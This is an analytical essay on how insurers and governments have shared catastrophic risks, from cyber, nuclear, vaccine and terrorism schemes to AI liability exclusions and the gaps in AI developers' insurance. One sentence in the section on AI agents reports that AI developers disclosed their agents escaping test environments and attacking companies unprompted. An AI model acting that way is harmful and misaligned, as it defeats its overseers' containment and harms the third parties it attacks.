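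If half of an insurer's 10,000 customers used PHP and attackers broke into 4 per cent of those, the insurer would receive 200 claims in a few weeks. In 2024 American cyber insurers received slightly more than one claim for every 100 policies, so an insurer of this size would normally expect about 110 claims in a whole year. According to *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026), insurers feared billions of dollars in claims, beyond what their risk models allowed for.

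By early November there had been millions of attempted attacks but few claims. Coalition's chief underwriting officer said that claims normally lag behind attacks and that the quiet was temporary. Coalition sells cyber insurance and security services, so it benefits when companies take the threat seriously. But attackers do sometimes wait before using access they have gained, so the low number of early claims cannot show whether the fixes arrived in time.

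### Did cyber insurers improve security?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers help companies pay for incidents and limit their liability but do little to make them more secure, and they expect the same with AI. As part of their evidence, they note that insurers often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation after a break-in. If investigators write down that a company had failed to switch on a safeguard, people suing the company may obtain the document, so the lawyers sometimes discourage anyone from recording or sharing such findings.

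This practice destroys the kind of evidence that anaesthetists found in insurers' closed files. A cyber insurer may have thousands of ransomware claims and still not know which victims had multi-factor authentication.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes the point about lawyers and adds that they sometimes keep investigators from sharing findings even with the policyholder. He thinks laws requiring disclosure are the only real remedy. But he argues that the criticism of questionnaires is becoming outdated. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and work with cloud providers that already hold much of the information they need. They have also agreed on requirements such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Trout thinks insurers could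 do similar work for AI, given the right public policy.

Requiring a safeguard can improve security even if the insurer cannot price each customer's risk accurately, but it is difficult to check that customers have the safeguard in place. An external scan can find a web server running an old version of PHP, but it may miss an internal account that lacks multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers still rely on questionnaires to avoid annoying customers.

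Some evidence supports Trout's claim that insurers can measure risk from outside. Marsh McLennan and the security company Searchlight Cyber found that organisations mentioned on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, were more likely to suffer an attack and file a claim. An insurer could use these mentions to warn a customer or adjust the customer's premium, though the finding does not show that this prevents attacks.

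Evidence on the results of insurers' requirements is weaker. Average ransom payments by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 per cent in 2024, which the NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. Smaller payments reduce the cost of a successful attack, but they do not mean that fewer attacks succeed. In the same year, cyber claims in the United States rose by almost 40 per cent while the number of policies stayed the same. Claims might have risen even more without insurers' requirements, since attackers were also becoming more active.

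S&P Global partly credits insurers' security requirements and prevention services for the industry's profits. But the approximate claims cost per policy was about the same in 2024 as in 2022, and well above its level before the surge. Insurers may have stopped this cost from rising further, but there is no sign in these figures that they reduced it.

Present evidence better supports Schwarcz and Wolff's reading, because nobody has shown that cyber insurance reduces break-ins. Trout has good evidence that insurers' methods have improved since 2020, and insurers may now be preventing some attacks. They could test this by comparing claims from similar customers before and after those customers adopted a required safeguard, but first they would need reliable records of which safeguards each customer was using when it was attacked.

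## Nuclear power, vaccines and terrorism: when the state stepped in

Cyber insurers got through the ransomware losses by raising prices and narrowing cover, without help from the government. But private insurers would not carry alone the risk of nuclear accidents in the 1950s, vaccine injuries in the 1970s and 1980s, or terrorism after September 2001. Each time, Congress changed who would pay for the largest losses, but it asked for very different things in return.

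### The layers of nuclear cover

In the 1950s American electricity companies were wary of building reactors, because a single accident could ruin them. Insurers formed pools in the spring of 1956 to share the risk, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from 1959. The pools offered $60 million of liability cover, four times the most any other American industry had been able to buy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited an operator's liability to the total, $560 million. For large reactors, Congress later replaced the government cover with payments by the operators.

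The first layer today is a private policy for $500 million per plant site. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses and inspects American reactors.)

If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. The first $500 million, the maximum premiums and a possible 5 per cent surcharge add up to about $16.3 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability there. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and that the act does not specify a source for the money.

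Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The private policy pays $500 million, and reactor owners split the rest, owing about $47 million per reactor. Because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, collecting the money takes two years. If the damage is $30 billion, the two layers leave $13.7 billion unpaid, and collecting the owners' share takes more than six years. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so it depends on their still being solvent.

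In return for the cap, operators accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the cover available.

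### The pool and the mutual

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that sells the first layer. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, each taking a fixed share of every policy. There are too few reactors for the pool to average its losses over many customers in one year, so it averages them over decades. It saves part of the premiums from quiet years to pay for later accidents and refunds some of that money if claims stay low.

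This arrangement has been unusually stable. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), notes that nuclear cover remained available in the mid-1980s, when many other businesses could not buy liability insurance. ANI raised its limit from $200 million to $300 million after the attacks of 2001, although several members left because they feared terrorism at nuclear plants. ANI supplied much of the material for this account. The same report shows that ANI's 2019 limit of $450 million was worth less after inflation than the original $60 million.

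*Engineering for Safety* describes how engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants to set premiums and recommend ways to prevent losses. A poor result can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. This suggests that ANI can tell safer plants from riskier ones, though it does not establish how much ANI adds to what the NRC and the Institute already know.

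Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by the operators. It covers damage to their own plants and their losses when a reactor is out of service. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure the cost of making a damaged site safe, currently for at least $1.06 billion. Only NEIL sells this cover. The rating agency AM Best says NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay for two losses at the full limit. NEIL also reinsured 27 per cent of ANI's liability risk in 2019. Operators therefore have several financial reasons to worry about badly run plants owned by others.

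### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout argues that nuclear insurers priced a catastrophic risk well with almost no data. According to Trout, they expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), while a government study estimated one every 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be closer to the actual rate.

In a 1981 report for the NRC, Chernick and colleagues inferred that estimate from premiums; the insurers did not publish it. The average liability premium that year was $380,000 per reactor, of which about 30 per cent went on expenses, leaving $266,000 for claims. The pool would break even with one major accident every 350 reactor-years if each cost it $93 million, or one every 275 if each cost $73 million. After allowing for refunds and investment income, and making similar calculations for property insurance,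 Chernick and colleagues settled on about one accident every 400 reactor-years, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

These premiums date from two years after Three Mile Island. By then American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years with one serious accident, so insurers could have reached a similar figure from that record alone. Premiums from before the accident are a better test. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, used premiums quoted in 1973 to infer a chance of about one in 1,700 for accidents that would use up most of the available cover (Wood 1981, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*). Wood calculates that the premiums implied a chance of about one in 1,060 for an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, while the government study, published in 1975, implied one in 33,000.

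If the true rate was one accident in 500 reactor-years, the insurers were therefore too optimistic by a factor of about two, and the government by a factor of 66. A single accident is weak evidence for any rate, however. Chernick and colleagues also distrusted Denenberg's method, which relied on the price of the last million dollars of cover. Operators had to buy the whole policy, so the price of one part of it might mean little.

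The figures of one in 400 and one in 20,000 also describe different events. The government study estimated how often a reactor core would melt, while the insurers' premiums had to cover any accident that led to large claims. Chernick and colleagues call the results "not strictly comparable". But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if every meltdown had cost the pool its full $160 million, the government's figure would have justified a premium of only about $13,000.

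A premium may also include a charge for uncertainty. If half of the $266,000 was such a charge, the break-even rate falls from one accident in 350 reactor-years to one in 700. With 95 reactors, a rate of one in 400 reactor-years would mean a serious accident about every four years, and the United States has had none on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. Plants may have become safer, or the insurers may have charged too much. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for safer plants, but the regulator and the industry's institute were also demanding improvements. The record supports the more modest claim that insurers with their own money at stake were rightly more sceptical than the government.

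### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap lets nuclear companies avoid the full cost of the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost is $1 million a year, but the industry would pay at most $16.3 billion, so its share is $163,000. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $837,000. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Three reactors released radiation there, and the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

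Supporters reply that victims get reliable compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Wood, who favoured a higher cap, conceded that abolishing it would not guarantee full payment, because an operator can pay no more than it is worth. The cap has since risen greatly and now adjusts for inflation. The cap's effect on safety is uncertain. An operator that suffers a meltdown loses an expensive reactor however much the public can claim, so a higher cap might change its behaviour only a little.

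### Swine flu and childhood vaccines

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and health officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. President Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country. The vaccine manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the programme, and the manufacturers would not supply vaccine without protection from liability.

Insurers had reason to refuse coverage even if they thought the vaccine was safe. If tens of millions of people receive an injection within a few months, many will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some will sue. The law had also become less predictable. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held a manufacturer liable for failing to warn a child's parents about the risks of a polio vaccine, although the vaccine itself was not defective.

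In August 1976 Congress required people injured by the swine flu vaccine to claim against the federal government, which could then recover money from a negligent manufacturer. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials halted the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The expected pandemic never came. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people, or about 400 in all. About 4,000 people filed claims for various injuries, and the government paid roughly $90 million, or a little over $2 per person vaccinated. The insurers had been right to fear a large number of claims, although the industry could have afforded the eventual cost.

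A decade later, manufacturers of the combined childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced a surge in lawsuits. Nine suits were filed between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s there were more than 200 a year, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

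Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme. An injured person applies to a federal fund without having to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. A tax on vaccines pays for the fund. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of a vaccine against three diseases contributes $2.25. The scheme caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

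Claimants can reject the fund's decision and sue, but *Bruesewitz* barred them from arguing that a vaccine's design was defective. Two dissenting judges objected that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers adopted safer designs. The tax doesn't encourage safer designs either, since it is the same for a safe vaccine and a riskier one against the same disease.

### Terrorism after 2001

American insurers used to include terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism, and insurers began to exclude it. Trout reports that O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Airlines could not legally fly without insurance for damage on the ground, so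 the federal government began selling it to them.

In a 2002 article for the policy magazine *Regulation*, Anne Gron and Alan Sykes examined the case for government help. Gron was one of the economists behind the capacity-constraint model. She and Sykes thought insurers were again temporarily short of surplus, and expected private cover to return as insurers rebuilt it. They also warned that public cover could outlast the shortage. Some insurers were already willing to cover airlines again, but the airlines objected to the price, and the government kept extending its own programme.

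The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, at a price the insurers chose. In return, the government agreed to share the losses, at first for three years. Customers did not have to buy the cover. Congress has extended the programme repeatedly, and the 2019 extension runs to the end of 2027.

The programme applies once insured losses from officially certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Under the original terms for 2003, the insurer would have paid only $133 million. Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for losses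 above an annual total of $100 billion.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government can later recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The programme paid no claims in its first two decades because officials never certified an attack. Gron and Sykes were right that government support would be hard to end. Nobody can know how much cover insurers would have sold without it.

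### What the state asked for in return

| Scheme | Who pays for large losses | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Private pool, then all reactor operators, up to a cap | Operators buy the largest private policy available, pay for one another's accidents and accept inspections |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Federal government | Manufacturers reimburse the government if they were negligent |
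| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Fund financed by a tax on doses | Manufacturers pay the tax, and doctors report certain injuries |
| Terrorism, 2002 | Insurers and the government, up to $100 billion a year | Insurers offer cover, and policyholders may pay a surcharge later |

Only the nuclear scheme combined financial protection with close inspection by insurers. The Food and Drug Administration already licensed vaccines and inspected factories under other laws, but the vaccine compensation schemes did not add inspectors with money at stake. The terrorism programme does not require building owners to improve their security.

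### Copying these schemes for AI

Trout proposes adapting the nuclear arrangements to the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models, preferably through a mutual in which the developers would insure one another against catastrophes. The mutual could return unused premiums to its members, borrow their engineers to assess risks, and pay for safety research that benefits them all.

A developers' mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. An accident that left $4.5 billion to share would cost 95 reactors about $47 million each, but it would cost five developers $900 million each. Electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they set up NEIL, so they could share information about their failures without helping a rival, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Developers might also undercharge themselves, as Florida's physician-owned malpractice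 insurer did. Antitrust law would prevent the mutual from arbitrarily refusing to admit a competitor.

If developers did not form a mutual voluntarily, Trout would make cover compulsory. The requirement would apply only to leading developers and to specified catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of biological weapons. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. A captive, which is an insurer owned by the developer itself, would not count because it would be too close to the developer to restrain it.

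The main objection is that insurers may not sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if anyone offered it. If no one did, the law would in effect ban the developer from operating. Trout accepts that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

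Trout proposes threatening insurers with a compulsory joint underwriting association and cites American Nuclear Insurers as a precedent. But insurers formed the nuclear pools a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, and Arceneaux and colleagues describe American Nuclear Insurers as voluntary. The medical malpractice associations of the 1970s are a closer precedent for compulsion, and some of them set premiums too low.

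Compulsory insurance could also discourage the government from developing its own expertise in AI safety. Trout replies that private and public supervision can support each other, and that the threat of government action keeps private supervisors honest. Nuclear power works this way, but its insurers operate alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down. A law that copied only the insurance would omit the regulator, which is the stronger part of the system.

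A public insurer of last resort would pay for losses too large for developers or private insurers. It would protect victims if a developer could not pay, and might persuade private insurers to cover the first layer of losses. However, the government would have to price a risk that the market had declined. If it charged nothing in advance, as in the terrorism programme, careful and careless developers would get the same protection for free. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would create severe moral hazard, and suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help set premiums after considerable further work.

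The government could instead collect money from all developers after a catastrophe, as the second nuclear layer does from reactor owners. This would keep more of the cost within the industry, but only if the other developers could still pay. Reactor owners can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but an AI catastrophe might cause every developer to lose investors and customers just when it had to pay.

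## How insurers have responded to AI since 2025

Most American businesses have liability insurance policies that don't mention generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the insurer may have to pay because no clause excludes AI, which is known as silent cover. Since 2025 some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, while others sell affirmative cover, which explicitly names those losses.

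### Silent cover

A general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when bad advice or faulty work costs a client money.

Which policy applies depends on the harm. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, according to CSIS. Because the customer lost only money, a general liability policy would not normally have paid even without an AI exclusion, though a professional liability policy might have. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives. A company usually needs a separate crime policy to cover such a loss, and CSIS says most companies do not have one.

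AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, make cyber policies harder to apply. If a policy covers losses from unauthorised access, and an agent deletes a company's customer records using a password the company gave it, the insurer could argue that the access was authorised. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that agents have raised such questions about existing policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without being instructed to.

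*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, and that the think tank expected disputes over cyber, professional and other liability claims. Insurers had probably not charged for the risk either. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks.

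### The ISO exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional AI exclusions. The descriptions below follow Verisk's summary in Carrier Management, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | Example |
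|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | A wrong AI-written instruction in a ladder's manual leads to a fall |

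An insurer that uses CG 40 48 still covers the customer who breathed the fumes. One that uses CG 40 47 does not.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this definition broad. It clearly covers chatbots and image generators, but the word "responses" could extend it much further. Lyons describes a camera system on a production line that wrongly passes an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Such a system may only accept or reject parts. An insurer could call each decision a response, while the manufacturer could reply that sorting parts generates nothing.

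The phrase "arising out of" may cause more trouble. American courts often read it to require only some causal connection, not the main cause. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer that chose it. Suppose an engineer uses an AI assistant to write part of a program that tests ladders, a colleague checks the program, and a ladder that passed the test collapses three years later. Under a broad reading, the insurer owes nothing if the AI-written code contributed at all to the ladder's approval, while under a narrower one it must show that an error by the AI caused the collapse.

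Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, expects AI to become "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. Marsh's clients want broad cover, so the company has an interest in opposing exclusions. But Studer's point matters because an AI exclusion removes more cover as businesses use AI in more of their ordinary work. Courts in different states may also disagree about what the new exclusions mean, as they did about the pollution exclusion.

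Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Priest similarly interpreted the new exclusions of the 1980s as attempts to keep the rest of the cover on sale. This argument is stronger for CG 40 48, which leaves injury cover in place, than for a clause that excludes every AI-related claim from the cover of a business that uses AI everywhere.

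### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers' cover, professional liability, and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage other people's money, such as pension funds. CSIS reports that the exclusion bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. According to Carrier Management, it also reportedly applies to claims that a policyholder failed to notice that someone else's material came from AI, and to claims about the policyholder's own rules for using AI.

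The word "alleged" matters because insurers usually decide whether to defend a lawsuit based on what the claimant alleges. CSIS points out that a weak assertion that AI was involved could therefore trigger the exclusion. But claimants want the defendant to have insurance money to pay them, so they may leave AI out of their complaints where they can. This would also make AI losses harder to count.

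Berkley's exclusion affects more of today's lawsuits than the ISO forms do. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and companies' statements to investors. If shareholders sue a company's directors for exaggerating what its AI can do, Berkley's exclusion would apply directly. Nobody has suffered a physical injury in such a case, so CG 35 08 is irrelevant and the general liability forms probably are too. McMullin thinks directors' and professional liability policies may produce the first court cases over AI exclusions.

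Some insurers instead keep covering AI losses under their cyber and professional policies but cap them at a small part of the total cover. A company with a $10 million policy and a $250,000 cap on AI losses might reasonably tell its customers that it has AI cover, but still have to pay most of a serious AI claim itself.

### Approved forms and policies sold

In April 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses from business policies. CSIS, which cites this figure, adds that more than 60 property and liability insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway are among those that have filed.

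Insurers do not have to use an approved form, and some may never do so. AIG told regulators that AI claims were likely to increase over time, but said it had no plans to use its exclusion. The 80 per cent approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often regulators approve other exclusions. If they approve nearly all of them, the lower rate would suggest some resistance to AI exclusions.

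There is much less evidence about the policies insurers have actually sold. Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. In August 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 "records in force" of generative AI exclusions. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a similar number, possibly from the same count. Even if each record is a separate policy, a few thousand is a tiny share of a market that serves millions of businesses.

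The number may have grown since. In November, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But the title is stronger than these figures support, because a business whose policy does not mention AI may well have cover. Many business policies run for a year and renew in January, so the January 2027 renewals should show more clearly how many insurers intend to use the forms they prepared.

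CSIS also relies on an analysis, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association published in October 2025. It compares 14 types of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy, making 112 combinations. Cover is available in 13 of them, limited in nine and excluded in 90. These exclusions overstate how far insurers have retreated from AI, because they never meant every policy to cover every risk. Only specialist intellectual property policies cover patent infringement, for example, so patents alone account for seven exclusions that have little to do with AI. Cover remained available for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects, but CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 allow insurers to remove that cover.

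### Policies that name AI

In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. This settles at least some of the questions that silent cover leaves open for existing customers, who do not need to buy a separate policy.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a different product called aiSure, which insures how well an AI system performs. Munich Re evaluates a tool, such as one that screens mortgage applications, before covering it. Suppose the company that sells such a tool guarantees no more than 20 errors in every 1,000 applications and promises its customers $2,000 for each error above that. If a lender finds 35 errors in 1,000 applications, the seller owes the lender $30,000, and the insurer reimburses the seller.

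A guarantee like this avoids much of the difficulty malpractice insurers faced, because both sides can count the errors within months without needing a court to decide whether anyone was careless. But it covers only the excess errors. If rejected applicants sued the lender for discrimination, the guarantee would not pay for the lender's defence or damages unless the policy also included liability cover.

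Newer companies, including Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), specialise in AI risks. AIUC also has a safety standard for AI agents. Specialist agencies like these commonly design, price and sell policies on behalf of established insurers, which pay most of the claims. This lets an insurer try a new line without building its own expertise, but an agency that earns commission on premiums and bears few of the losses has a reason to charge too little. Harrington and Danzon suspected that heavily reinsured companies had a similar incentive in the early 1980s.

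Specialist AI insurance pays at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, according to CSIS. That would easily cover a claim like Air Canada's, but not the $110 million that one claimant is seeking from Google for defamation in its AI-generated search summaries. Businesses that lose general liability cover may also have trouble finding an equivalent. Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the cover that the exclusions removed. Admitted insurers are licensed in the state, normally have to follow its rules on prices and policy wording, and are backed by its guaranty fund. Other insurers usually lack that backing.

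In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 per cent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for a policy that expressly included generative AI. Their answers did not commit them to buying, and the extra premiums may be small. If 10,000 businesses that each pay $10,000 a year added 10 per cent, their insurer would collect an extra $10 million, less than half of one full payout on a $25 million policy. Unless large claims prove very rare, an insurer could offer that price only with low limits.

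There have been too few claims so far to tell whether any of these prices are right. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Lawsuits are increasing, however. According to Testudo, which sells insurance against such suits and so benefits from the attention, the cumulative number of American suits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The investment research firm Wolfe Research also estimated that consumer suits over AI rose by 140 per cent in 2025, to about 800. This growth is compatible with few insurance claims, because many of the suits are still open, some of the largest are against a few developers, and others may fall outside the defendants' policies.

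### What the developers can buy

In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers whose pirated books it had used to train its Claude models. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An earlier ruling had found that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The payment per book was modest, but the total was large because the company had done the same thing hundreds of thousands of times.

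Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. This does not prove that Anthropic had tried and failed to get more cover. Its policies may have had low limits or excluded copyright claims, and insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that build AI models. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, but OpenAI's policy covers different risks and may have a different price.

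A loss as large as Anthropic's settlement would be five times OpenAI's insurance cover. OpenAI faces copyright suits from the New York Times and a group of authors. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are also suing it, and in June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into the company. A general liability policy would ordinarily cover a death, which is a bodily injury, unless it had an exclusion like CG 40 47, but most copyright claims over training data need more specialised insurance.

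Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public, and did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The company disclosed that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). According to Sellers, the filing also mentions the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance.

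Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls filings of this kind mostly "repetitious boilerplate". Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence of the size of its insurance gap, though it is consistent with what Kalinich said about developers in general and with the limits insurers quoted to Trout.

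Anthropic can pay for large losses itself. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, so the copyright settlement is slightly more than 1 per cent of that. The company then raised more from its $81.3 billion share sale in November, which made the last $450 million of the settlement due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). A developer this rich needs insurance for ordinary lawsuits less than an obstetrician does. It would need help only with a loss so large that insurers would also hesitate to cover it.

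OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, as Microsoft, Meta and Google did for some of their cyber and platform risks. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $400 million lawsuit, the captive pays with the developer's own money. A captive may bring tax advantages and access to reinsurers, but only reinsurance would move any of the loss to someone else. The doctors' mutuals of the 1970s shared each loss among thousands of members, which a captive with one owner cannot do.

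### The gap for deployers

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe to deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a model and builds a chatbot whose advice injures someone, and a court orders the retailer to pay $5 million. The retailer can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If its general liability policy includes CG 40 47, its insurer pays nothing, and the retailer has to pay at least $4.8 million itself.

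The injured person never agreed to the developer's terms and could try to sue the developer as well. The cap limits only what the retailer can recover under its contract. Developers also make an exception for intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect customers against. Sellers reports that some of Anthropic's promises to cover other parties' losses have no upper limit. A developer that makes this promise to thousands of customers is in effect insuring them, but unlike an insurer, it doesn't have to hold surplus against the claims.

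### Is this another crisis?

CSIS describes a retreat by insurers that could seriously slow the adoption of AI, because for most businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. AI developers are an exception, as they have grown very fast with little insurance relative to the claims against them. The argument is stronger for smaller deployers, because business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance. A contractor could therefore lose work because of an exclusion even if it never has an AI-related claim.

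The market so far does not resemble the crises of the 1970s and 1980s, when premiums multiplied within months and insurers stopped covering doctors, midwives and day-care centres altogether. In the third quarter of 2026, Marsh recorded a 5 per cent fall in commercial insurance prices worldwide. That average includes property and other lines, so it could hide problems in some kinds of liability cover. But insurers do not seem to be short of surplus, and those adopting exclusions are generally offering to renew the rest of the policy.

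For most deployers, the evidence is consistent with ordinary caution by insurers. Insurers have obtained the right to exclude a risk they cannot yet price, but many have not used it. Competition may restrain them for a while, since McMullin notes that a sweeping AI exclusion makes a policy less attractive to buyers. That restraint would weaken in a hard market, when customers have fewer alternatives and insurers could start using exclusion forms that regulators have already approved.

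Insurers are also developing a new line of AI insurance, much as they developed cyber insurance when they removed silent cyber from their other policies. Lyons thinks the pattern is repeating faster with AI. Buyers could face a gap in cover, because a business can lose silent cover at its next renewal, while affirmative cover with adequate limits may take years to develop. Developers that want more than a few hundred million dollars of cover already face a shortage. Their position is closer to that of the electricity companies in the 1950s, before insurers pooled their money to cover reactors.

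## Whether AI harms share the causes of the past crises

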